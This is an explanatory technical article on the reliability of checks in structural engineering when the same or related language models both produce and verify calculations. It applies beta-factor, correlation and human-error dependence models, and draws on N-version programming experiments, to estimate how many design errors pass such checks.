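# Common-cause failure when the same language model designs and checks

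## The independent design check and the language-model checker

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. For example, a flood stops both pumps in a basement, however reliable each is alone. Engineering design relies on one engineer to produce a calculation and another to check it, so a wrong design reaches the building site only if both make a mistake. This protects people because two engineers are unlikely to make the same error. Engineers can now give either job to a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce prose, calculations and computer code on request. When the same model or two closely related models do both jobs, there is less reason to expect different errors.

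In this section, the designer is the person or model that produces the work, and the checker is the person or model that decides whether it is right. The section is about honest errors. A model that deliberately hid a fault from its checker would pose a different problem.

### Structural calculations and how people check them

A structural calculation shows that a part of a structure can carry the loads that will act on it. The engineer estimates the loads, multiplies them by safety factors from a design code, works out the forces in the part, and compares them with what the part can resist.

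Take a steel floor beam in an office, 6 m long, resting freely on a support at each end and carrying a strip of floor 3 m wide. The floor itself weighs 4 kN per square metre (a kilonewton, kN, is roughly the weight of 100 kg), and the engineer allows another 2.5 kN per square metre for people and furniture. The Eurocodes, the European design codes that British engineers use, multiply these loads by 1.35 and 1.5. Each metre of beam therefore carries

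w = 3 × (1.35 × 4 + 1.5 × 2.5) = 27.45 kN/m

and the bending moment, the turning effect that tries to fold the beam, is greatest at the middle:

M = wL²/8 = 27.45 × 6²/8 ≈ 123.5 kNm.

A common rolled section in ordinary structural steel resists about 139.5 kNm, so the beam passes in bending. Shear, deflection and sideways buckling still need their own calculations. A real project contains hundreds of such sequences of calculations, most of them run in software.

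This short calculation can go wrong in quite different ways. The engineer may copy 27.45 as 24.75. The engineer may use wL²/12, which gives the largest moment in a beam whose ends cannot rotate, and get 82 kNm, which is too low. Or the room may be a file store, for which 2.5 kN per square metre is far too low, and the rest of the arithmetic is then correct but uses the wrong load.

What a check catches depends on the method. In a self-check, the designer rereads the work. In a review, someone else reads the designer's sheets and asks whether each line follows from the last. In a recalculation from the brief, the checker works from the drawings and the agreed criteria without seeing the designer's calculation, then compares the results. Recalculation usually catches the miscopied load, because the two results disagree. A review can easily miss the file-store error, because the reviewer sees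 the figure of 2.5 already written down in an otherwise consistent calculation. A checker who starts from the brief has to choose a load, and therefore has to ask what the room is for. But if the brief itself calls the room an office, recalculation will confirm the error.

In practice, "checked" can mean very different amounts of work. The certificate in the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, a guide to using software for engineering calculations, records a self-check by the designer and a review by a technical manager. The checking engineer then declares a level of check, and none of the levels is defined as including a fresh calculation. The lightest confirms that the designer followed the right process and did all the required calculations. Other levels cover spot checks on key elements, or a basic search for faults that could bring the structure down. The heaviest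 is a detailed examination of every element.

### Check categories 0 to 3

British highway engineering has stricter rules because four bridges failed during erection around 1970: over the Yarra in Australia, at Milford Haven in Wales, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. A committee of inquiry under the physicist Alec Merrison examined the design and erection of steel box-girder bridges. According to National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), the Ministry of Transport then settled on three rules. The government would continue to examine design criteria and methods, but not computations. It would require a certificate that somebody had independently checked the design and the computations. For all but minor structures, it would also approve the bridge type, materials and methods of analysis in principle before detailed design.

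The approving authority still does not review calculations, even when a designer submits them. It agrees the premises at the start and accepts signed certificates at the end. The independent checker is the only party outside the design team who has to check the calculations, and no later stage of the approval procedure repeats that check.

National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and major trunk roads, publishes these rules as document CG 300 of the *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges* (DMRB). The details below come from version 0.2.1, which was current when the company published its *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges index* (2025) in April 2025. The company had superseded that version by April 2026.

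| Category | Typical structures | Who may check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls over 1.5 m and under 2.5 m high; no departures from standards | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m with little skew; retaining walls from 2.5 m to under 7 m; no departures from standards | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
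| 2 | Everything outside the other categories | A check team independent of the design team, possibly in the same organisation |
| 3 | Structures that need sophisticated analysis, or have features such as a span over 50 m, a suspension system, a moving deck or post-tensioned concrete | A check team from a separate organisation |

The boundaries between categories are flexible. The designer proposes a category and the authority agrees or changes it, considering the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and its cost over the structure's life. *Design and Check Certificates*, on the Designing Buildings Wiki, describes one combined certificate for Categories 0 and 1 and separate design and check certificates for Categories 2 and 3.

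The checker is a colleague of the designer when the stakes are lowest, another team as they rise, and another firm when they are highest. In every category, National Highways requires the checker's analytical models to be independent of the designer's and forbids the two to exchange calculation sheets. They may talk during the work to see whether their results are comparable, and they need not use the same method. The checker therefore has to recalculate from the brief, not just review the designer's sheets.

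The designer and checker still work from the same premises by intention, since both sign the approval in principle. The designer also proposes the checker, although for Category 3 the authority must be satisfied with the checker's experience. The checker takes responsibility for the accuracy of every computer program used in the check, but the 2025 checking clauses do not require these programs to differ from the designer's. The procedure secures independence mainly by separating people and organisations, which does not prevent two firms from renting the same language model.

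### What two runs of a language model have in common

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them using a huge collection of text, called the training data, and then examples of wanted behaviour. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer issues a new version, so two engineers in different cities who use the same version are using the same weights.

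The model designs in one session and checks in another, where a session is one conversation together with the documents the user has supplied. In a fresh session, the model sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. Answers also differ because of sampling. At each step, the weights give a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program usually draws one of the likely fragments at random, so the same question can get a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time.

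Developers release models in families, whose members tend to share training data and methods but have their own weights. A same-model check uses the model that the designer used, a same-family check uses a different model from that family, and a cross-family check uses a model from another family. Product names are a poor guide to which kind of check a project has, because many firms sell or build tools, often called wrappers, that add an interface, instructions and a company's documents to a model that someone else trained.

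A fresh session therefore provides weaker separation than a second engineer does. It hides the designer's stated reasoning from the checker, but the model's weights are the same. If the training data contained a withdrawn clause of a design code far more often than its replacement, the weights still reflect that imbalance, which affects the check as it affected the design.

### The Institution's advice

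The Institution of Structural Engineers gives guidance on this in its *Calculation models* companion on large language models. The companion has no publication date, and the only date in it is June 2025, on a sample answer from ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-4.

Most of the advice is about producing work. The Institution tells engineers to treat an LLM as an inexperienced junior who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. They should give it the context (the country, the type of structure, the materials), split the task into small steps such as the moment resistance of a single beam, and specify the output, down to clause and equation numbers. They should also tell it which responsibilities stay with people. In the Institution's view, LLMs could not reliably perform calculations, so the engineer should ask for the procedure and have a person work through it. The engineer using the tool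 is responsible for the result and should challenge the answer against the design code, because the answer may contain equations that do not exist.

When an LLM has helped to produce a design, the checking engineer should treat the work as they would a graduate's and needs to know the calculation process well enough to judge it. The Institution had heard speculation that LLMs might approve structural designs without human review, and it strongly discourages this. It says engineers cannot currently rely on LLMs as independent checkers because the models lack the "experience, judgment, and contextual understanding to recognise subtle but serious errors".

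The Institution's detailed rules vary by highway category. For Categories 0 and 1, the designer may use an LLM to tidy grammar and formatting or to spot omissions and inconsistencies in their own reasoning. Once the designer issues the work for review, a competent human engineer with a professional licence must check it and accept responsibility. For Categories 2 and 3, the designer must also record which LLM the design team used, including private and custom-built tools, and hand over that record with the design. The checker should then use neither that LLM nor any tool based on the same underlying model. The Institution reasons that many company tools are wrappers around commercial models, so two products with different names may behave alike and lead to "common blind spots" in design and check.

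These two objections are separate. The objection about lack of judgement concerns the ability of models in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, including at calculation, so the claim needs to be reassessed with each generation. The objection about blind spots applies even to a capable model. A better model makes fewer design errors, but the remaining ones will not necessarily be found when the same model checks the design. The Institution offers no measurements on this point and says only that such tools "may behave similarly".

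The rule is also stricter than CG 300, the standard it builds on, in one respect, but it leaves two gaps. The Institution of Structural Engineers reads Category 2 and 3 checks as requiring independence in "process and tooling" as well as people, whereas the 2025 text of CG 300 calls for independent analytical models and lets the checker choose the program. On a strict reading, however, the ban covers only the same underlying model, so one version of a developer's model could check the work of another version in the same family. For Categories 0 and 1, the Institution does not say whether the human checker may consult the model that the designer used.

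Keeping the designer and checker on different models also requires finding out which model each tool uses. The Institution groups LLM tools into web-based services, tools integrated in office or design software, and siloed systems inside a company's own infrastructure. This grouping shows where confidential data will go, but not which model a tool runs on. The Institution's example of an integrated tool is Microsoft Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, so a designer using ChatGPT and a checker using Copilot could satisfy every organisational rule for Category 3 and still share a model.

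### The case against a same-model check, and the reply

Behind the Institution's rule stands an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. The designer and the checker share a model.
2. Models that share weights make the same errors.
3. A model that would make an error also fails to notice it in finished work.
4. So the check adds little.

A proper handover record shows whether the designer and checker used the same model on a given project. The claim that shared weights lead to shared errors is plausible for errors that come from training. If training has given a model a consistent tendency to treat ordinary beam connections as rigid, it will use wL²/12 in both the designer's and the checker's sessions. Only measurement can establish how many of a model's errors recur in this way.

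A model that makes an error in a design may still catch it in a check, because producing and recognising are different tasks. Similarly, a person who would not have thought of the right formula may well see that a wrong one does not fit the drawing. How much this matters depends on the type of check. A model that reviews finished sheets has a chance to recognise the fault, so a common-cause failure requires it to miss the fault as well. In a recalculation, the checker never sees the designer's sheets. If the same model makes the same error twice, the two results agree and the beam passes, even if the model would have recognised the error on the sheets. Recalculation, which National Highways prefers for human checkers, could therefore be more vulnerable to common-cause failure than review when a single model fills both roles, at least for errors that repeat.

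One good argument for same-model checking is that judging can be easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one line. Similarly, a structural designer must search a catalogue for a suitable section, while the checker need only put that section's properties into a formula. Where such a test exists, a model may catch errors in work it could not reliably do itself. The argument is weaker for omissions. If the designer forgot that snow drifts against a parapet, the calculation sheets contain no line about drifting snow to test, and the checker has to think of the load unprompted, as the designer should have.

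The other reply is that many errors are chance slips. Sampling makes a model's output vary, so a model that miscopied 27.45 as 24.75 is unlikely to repeat the error at the same place in a fresh session. A second run helps catch such errors even if it uses the same weights. Some of the faults in the ChatGPT answer that the Institution reproduces look like chance slips, notably arithmetic mistakes in long calculations. Invented formulae are harder to classify, since a model may invent one once or produce the same one every time. The proportion of chance slips will probably also fall as tools improve. An engineer who has the model do its sums with an ordinary calculation program removes many of them, and a larger share of the remaining errors will then be misreadings and wrong assumptions, which are more likely to recur.

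Both sides of this dispute can accept that a same-model check has some value but is not as good as a second engineer. It takes minutes, and the Institution of Structural Engineers lets designers use an LLM to look for gaps in their own reasoning. The disagreement is over whether such a check may replace the independent one. That depends on the share of the designer's errors that the checker is bound to miss for the same reason, which corresponds to the beta factor in reliability engineering.

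## Common-cause failure and what it does to a second check

The beta factor comes from the nuclear industry of the 1970s. Reactor safety systems contain duplicate pumps, valves and sensors, and engineers needed to know how often the duplicates would fail together. Their arithmetic applies to a designer and a checker with few changes. It gives how many wrong designs pass a check for a given amount of shared error and shows when another check is worth having.

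### Independent, cascading and common-cause failures

Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in every 100 attempts, and their failures are independent. Both will then fail together by coincidence once in 10,000 attempts, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply.

In a cascading failure, one breakdown causes the next. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, gives the example of the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America. When components share a load and one drops out, the others have to carry more. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several components fail without one failure leading to another. Zio's example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, which damaged cables serving several safety systems at once.

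A shared cause reaches both components through what reliability engineers call a coupling mechanism. For two pumps, this may be a shared room, power supply or technician. When one language model both designs and checks, the cause may be a gap in its training data, and the coupling mechanism is the weights that both sessions use.

Human error is harder to classify because people work in sequence. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, Samanta and Mitra (1981) looked at technicians who calibrate a row of identical instruments. A technician who sets the first one wrongly is more likely to set the others wrongly too, but a mistake on the last one cannot affect the first. Samanta and Mitra therefore treated such errors as a separate class of cascading failure, with its own mathematics.

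A design check also runs in one direction, from designer to checker, and it can fail in two ways. In the file-store example, the model may choose the wrong load in both sessions, which is a common-cause failure. Or the designer's failure may trigger the checker's, if the checker would have chosen the right load on its own but accepts the wrong one only because it is on the sheet. Recalculating from the brief prevents only the triggered failure.

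### The beta factor

Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced a way to calculate with common causes that needs only one extra number. He split the failures of a component into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable all the duplicates together, and the remaining share, 1 − β, strikes each component separately. If Q is the probability that one pump fails, then

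P(both pumps fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925 attempts. If the pumps failed independently, it would be one in 10,000. A common cause behind a tenth of each pump's failures therefore makes a double failure almost eleven times as likely. The term βQ accounts for nearly all of that probability.

The beta-factor model assumes that the share β is constant and that a common cause always disables every component in the group. This is too pessimistic, since nuclear operating records show that shared causes often leave some components working. The exaggeration can be slight for groups of up to three or four components, but it grows in larger ones.

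The model is now routine in industrial safety. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, gives a method for common-cause failures in an annex to IEC 61508, its standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. The annex is non-binding guidance and covers only hardware-related failures. Engineers score the installation on a checklist, which includes how well it separates the duplicate channels, and convert the score into a value of β. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a workshop for practitioners from the 61508 Association, includes common causes in its worked example, which calculates how often a safety function in a process plant will fail when needed. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, takes β from operating experience, so its values rest on counts of actual failures rather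 than the structured judgement used in the checklist.

### How many errors escape

For a design check, let p be the probability that the designer produces a wrong design. The wrong designs fall into two groups. In a share β of them, the checker is bound to miss the error for the reason that led the designer to make it. In the rest, the checker misses the error with the ordinary miss rate q. The checker's miss rate over all wrong designs is therefore

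β + (1 − β)q,

and the probability that a design is wrong and also passes the check is

P(escape) = p[β + (1 − β)q].

If p = 0.10, then 100 of 1,000 designs are wrong. The values of β and q in the table are illustrative.

| Check | Errors the checkers are bound to miss | Other errors missed | Wrong designs that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker: β = 0, q = 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Same model: β = 0.3, q = 0.10 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
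| Same model, run twice: β = 0.3, q = 0.10 | 30 | 0.7 | about 31 |
| Different model: β = 0.1, q = 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Different, weaker model: β = 0.1, q = 0.30 | 10 | 27 | 37 |

The same-model check is far better than none, since it stops 63 of the 100 wrong designs. But an engineer who had tested the checker only on errors without a common cause would expect it to stop 90. The engineer would therefore expect 10 escapes instead of 37, an underestimate of almost three quarters.

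The formula does not account for false alarms. A checker that rejects every design has β = 0 and q = 0, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct design. So q means little unless the engineer also knows how often the checker rejects correct designs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, applied the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They start from the components that the two systems share, such as the model version, the tools and the safety filters. Each shared component c has some probability γ_c of making both systems miss the same fault. If these components act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

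γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)(1 − γ₃)…

and β = γ/p. Two shared components with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, for instance, give γ = 0.0298, which with p = 0.10 is a β of about 0.3. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the product overstates γ if two components fail through the same mechanism, and nobody can yet estimate the separate probabilities.

Their model leads to the same escape formula but gives the auditor and the audited system the same overall miss probability p, so p and β determine q. For p = 0.10 and β = 0.3, q is 0.072, and 35 wrong designs escape instead of 37. This restriction suits two systems that do the same task, as in a recalculation. In a review, the checker's ordinary miss rate may differ greatly from the designer's error rate, so q needs its own value.

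### The floor under repeated checks

With n checkers that all share the same common causes with the designer, and whose other misses are independent of one another, the formula becomes

P(escape) = p[β + (1 − β)qⁿ].

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the escape probability approaches pβ. In the example, one same-model checker lets 37 wrong designs through, two let 30.7 through, and three let 30.07 through. Adding more same-model checkers cannot bring the number below 30.

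A better designer does not necessarily lower the floor. Suppose an improved model makes half as many errors, so that p falls to 0.05. If β stays at 0.3, the floor falls to 15. But if the improvement removes only chance slips, 50 of the 70 errors that had no common cause, then the remaining 50 errors include all 30 of the shared ones. β rises to 0.6, and the floor stays at 30. In that case the check catches a smaller share of the errors, even though the checker has not become worse.

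The floor exists in practice only to the extent that the checker is certain to miss a common-cause error. Ghanem and Al-Bander qualified their result on this point after a reader, Taiko Toeda, replicated their calculations. They took a case in which 100 faults in 1,000 get past one system and 49 get past two. The beta-factor model can reproduce these figures, and predicts that about 46 faults will get past three systems and the same number past nine. A model of shared difficulty, in which some faults are much harder to find than others but none is certain to escape, reproduces the figures equally well. It predicts 32 escapes with three systems and 9 with nine, and has no floor.

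So a test of one designer with one checker cannot show whether more checkers would help, because the predictions differ only when at least three systems have attempted the same tasks. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore describe the floor they calculate from pairs as an upper limit. They still expect some floor wherever a fault makes every copy of a model fail.

The step that combines the results can also set a minimum failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies three language models whose answers go to a majority vote, and allows for failure of the program that counts the votes. If that program fails on 5% of tasks, the whole system fails on at least 5%, however many models vote. In a recalculation, the corresponding step is comparing the two results. A person who dismisses a real disagreement as a rounding difference lets the error through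 even when the checker was right.

### Independence and competence

Replacing the same-model checker with a different model reduces the escapes from 37 to 19 if both have an ordinary miss rate of 0.10. If the different model misses 30% of ordinary errors, 37 escape again, and the gain from independence has gone. In general, a replacement with values β₂ and q₂ improves on a checker whose miss rate is M only if

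q₂ < (M − β₂)/(1 − β₂).

With M = 0.37 and β₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.30, three times the ordinary miss rate of the same-model checker. The margin is much narrower if sharing a model matters less than assumed here. For example, with a same-model β of 0.15, M is 0.235 and the limit falls to 0.15.

Samanta and Mitra considered the same trade-off in nuclear maintenance and found that it may often be better to make each action more reliable and change the arrangement of the system than to try to reduce the dependence between failures. The design example is consistent with their finding about reliability. Halving p while holding β and q constant reduces the escapes from 37 to between 18 and 19, about as much as switching to a different, equally competent model.

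Tunctürk and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, three small or fast models released in 2025, to read hazard statements for chemical substances from saved web pages. On substances with at least two statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini made 7 in 69 and Qwen made 30 in 70. The majority vote of the three was wrong once in 70 runs. The vote was much more accurate than Qwen, but the experiment used only nine substances, too few to show whether the vote was better or worse than GPT-5-mini alone. A vote also differs from a check because two weak models can overrule a strong one.

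The comparison changes if the different model is added to the same-model checker instead of replacing it. The weaker different model (β = 0.1, q = 0.30) is bound to miss 10 errors. On the pessimistic assumption that all 10 are among the 30 that the same-model checker is bound to miss, the different model misses those 10, 6 of the other 20, and about 2 of the 7 ordinary errors that got past the first check. About 18 wrong designs then escape, compared with 31 after a second run of the same model. A checker that would be no improvement as a replacement can therefore catch many more errors than a repeat run when used as an addition, provided that somebody acts on an objection from either checker.

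### Values of β for language models

Ghanem and Al-Bander set β at 0.90 for an AI auditor from the same model family and version as the system under audit, and at 0.70 for a different version of the model. For a model from another company, they used 0.46, which they calculated from a published finding that nine language-model judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. They did not measure any of their β values for AI auditors directly. The judges in the published finding were rating generated text, not auditing, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the application of that finding to auditors indicative. For comparison, they give the range expected under IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of diverse design as roughly 0.005 to 0.05.

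The choice of β dominates the results. With β = 0.90 and Ghanem and Al-Bander's other settings, a same-family auditor catches 9.9% of the faults that the first system missed. They then assume that an internal audit team reports a discovered fault with probability 0.6, which gives their headline 5.9%. Varying β from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8 gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting these figures as detection rates for a real system. Their argument against adding more same-model auditors holds if the escape rate has any floor above the alternative's escape rate, but the 5.9% depends on the value they assumed for β.

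Tunctürk and colleagues varied the shared fraction from 0 to 1, and their upper estimate of the voting system's failure probability rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The effect was small because they applied the fraction to the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever failed. They used the strongest model because all three models cannot fail together more often than the best of them fails. Likewise, a designer and a checker can share few errors on a type of task if one of them almost never gets it wrong, however much their training overlaps.

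### The correlation form

Researchers who compare language models often report a correlation, written ρ, instead of β. Let A be the event that the designer fails on a task, and B the event that the checker fails on it, with probabilities pA and pB. If the failures are independent, both occur with probability pA·pB. The correlation is the excess over that product, divided by the standard deviations of the two events. Rearranging gives

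P(both fail) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB)).

For pA = pB = 0.10 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 37 joint failures in 1,000 tasks. This matches the earlier example because ρ equals β when q, pA and pB are equal. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's version, ρ = β(1 − q), so ρ and β differ slightly.

The correlation form makes no assumption about causes, so a researcher can calculate it directly from a table of right and wrong answers. However, a high ρ may reflect shared weights or just a few very hard tasks in the set. The correlation also describes only pairs, so it doesn't show what a third checker would do.

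Correlations are hard to compare between pairs with different failure rates. If the designer fails on 10% of tasks and the checker on 30%, both can fail on at most 10% of tasks, and ρ cannot exceed 0.51. At that value the check catches none of the designer's failures, although 0.51 looks like a moderate correlation.

The formula also fits a recalculation better than a review. In a recalculation, the designer and the checker both attempt every task, so both failure rates have a clear meaning. Even then, a joint failure leads to an escape only if the two wrong results agree closely enough to pass the comparison. In a review, the checker can miss an error only where one exists, so the miss rate β + (1 − β)q describes the situation more directly.

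### Dependence levels for people

Analysts of human error use a nearly identical formula. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann included it in their 1983 handbook for nuclear power stations, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst first estimates k, the probability that a person would fail at an action if it did not depend on the previous one, and then chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close the two actions are in time and space. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas for the probability that the later action fails if the earlier one has failed. The last two columns apply these formulas to an ordinary checker and to an exceptionally good one.

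| Dependence | Formula | k = 0.10 | k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A human checker with k = 0.10 who receives 100 wrong designs misses 10 at zero dependence, about 23 at moderate dependence and 55 at high dependence. For a checker with k = 0.001, even low dependence raises the miss rate fifty-fold. When a checker is very good, almost all the remaining risk comes from its dependence on the designer.

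Yang and Park show that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The checker's miss rate in the beta-factor model has the same form, with β in place of a and q in place of k. The same-model β of 0.3 in the design example would lie between moderate and high dependence. But the two numbers differ slightly in meaning, because β is the share of errors with a common cause, while a covers any influence of an earlier failure on a later one, including a checker's willingness to accept a figure that a colleague has written down.

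Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for the values of a, and they recommended revising them when data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts kept using them unchanged for over four decades. Choosing a level also requires judgement. Herberger and Boring object that the levels do not consistently span the range of possible dependence, and there is no level between one half and complete dependence. Neither THERP's levels nor the beta factor can represent negative dependence, in which a checker is especially good at finding the errors that a particular designer tends to make.

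Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate a from data. They used records of students starting up a simulated reactor, and counted how often a student who had failed at one action also failed at a later one. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 students and only one or two joint failures. A pair with no joint failures would have had an estimate of zero, so the eight pairs probably overstate dependence in general. They could not measure k, because every action in the exercise might already have been affected by earlier ones, so they took a value of 0.001 from another handbook method.

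The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure β for a language-model checker. If w is the number of wrong designs in a test and m is the number that the checker accepted, the formula rearranges to

β = (m/w − q)/(1 − q).

A checker that accepts 37 of 100 wrong designs has β = 0.3 if its ordinary miss rate, q, is 0.10, but β = 0.1 if q is 0.30. A more capable checker would help in the second case, while the first mainly requires a checker that differs from the designer. To choose between these remedies, an experimenter has to estimate q separately, on errors that the designer and checker have no common reason to miss.

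## Why separate people make the same errors

The earlier examples compared a same-model check with an independent checker, whose misses are unrelated to the designer's errors. Human checkers are not fully independent either. Two engineers who have never met may have learned from the same textbooks, work to the same design code and find the same clauses confusing, so some of their errors coincide. A same-model check should therefore be compared with a real second engineer. The best measurements of shared errors between separate people come from software, because an experimenter can run many people's programs on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

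### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

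Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference book. A program counted as finished once it had passed 200 random tests, a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

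Each program was reliable on its own. Six of the 27 never failed, the average one failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on fewer than 1%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

A shared classroom does not explain the overlap, since many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities. One Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one Virginia program failed. Checking the Virginia program against the Irvine program could have exposed errors only where the two gave different wrong answers. The Virginia program would have been a much better checker for the Irvine program, because it was right on almost two thirds of the inputs where the Irvine program failed.

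Most pairs overlapped far less. The published counts imply that when one program failed, a second program chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. That rate is about 36 times the 0.05% expected from independent programs, but still small in absolute terms. One exceptionally poor program lowers the 1.8% average because it produced half of all the failures, at least 8,400 of them on inputs that every other program handled correctly.

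The overlap looks larger in the program text. About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same errors as others.

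Running several versions still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. The vote was about 17 times as reliable, but if the programs had failed independently, its failure rate would have been about 0.000001. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), adds that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

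### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did three of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the problem too small to allow different solutions. They also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Avizienis expected better development practice to remove most of the faults before acceptance. He and his colleagues cited their own later study of six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

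Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates existed. The students had tested their programs themselves, and the 200 acceptance tests only checked that a program was fit for the experiment. They argued that the UCLA study had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults, and different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can also cause failures on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the six teams little freedom to differ.

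Their best evidence came from a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. The teams used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. After running 921,000 test inputs, the NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The NASA result answers most of the objections about method, but all these experiments used students, so how professionals would compare remains open. Knight and Leveson thought that students' errors might be more random than those of professionals, but they had no data on this. They also limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers working to commercial standards, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Not all of the other 30%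 were joint errors. The second version ran only if an automatic test had rejected the first version's result, so some failures may have got through because the test missed them.

High cost kept N-version programming rare for decades. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many programs written from one specification.

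### Shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why people who never communicate and share no component so often fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and most people's errors fall on the hard ones.

They describe this with a difficulty function, θ(x). Applied to structural design, θ(x) is the proportion of all the engineers who might do the job who would get task x wrong. Choose two of these engineers at random and have them work separately. On a particular task x, their errors are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To find how often both fail over a whole workload, average this product over all the tasks:

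P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over tasks, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between tasks. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both people fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every task is equally difficult. Tasks in any realistic workload differ in difficulty, so two people fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they have nothing in common except the tasks.

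Suppose that 90% of tasks are ordinary, with an error probability of 0.02, and 10% are hard, with an error probability of 0.5. In 1,000 tasks:

| Type of task | Number | First engineer wrong | Both engineers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 25.4 |

The average error probability is 0.068, so if the two engineers' errors were independent, both would fail with probability 0.068² = 0.0046, or fewer than 5 times per 1,000 tasks. The actual probability is 0.0254, about 5.5 times as high, because the first engineer's error is evidence that the task is hard. Any given task has a 10% chance of being hard, but once the first engineer has got it wrong, that chance rises to 50/68, or 74%, and the second engineer is likely to struggle too.

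In this example, the second engineer fails on 37% of the tasks that the first got wrong. The same-model checker with β = 0.3 and q = 0.10 has the same miss rate, although these engineers are separate people who took different training courses and work in different offices. An experimenter who took their average error rate of 0.068 as q would calculate a β of 0.33 for them. A joint failure rate alone is therefore little help in estimating the harm done by sharing a model. The experimenter also needs to know how often separate people, or unrelated models, fail together on the same tasks, because only the excess over that rate can come from the shared model.

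Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula sets the correlation between two systems to zero when they share no components. They call this an assumption, because reviewers with nothing in common still miss the same hard cases. They add that shared foundation models are a worse problem than the one seen in the software experiments, because two copies of a model have the same components from the start, while the programmers only happened to make the same mistakes.

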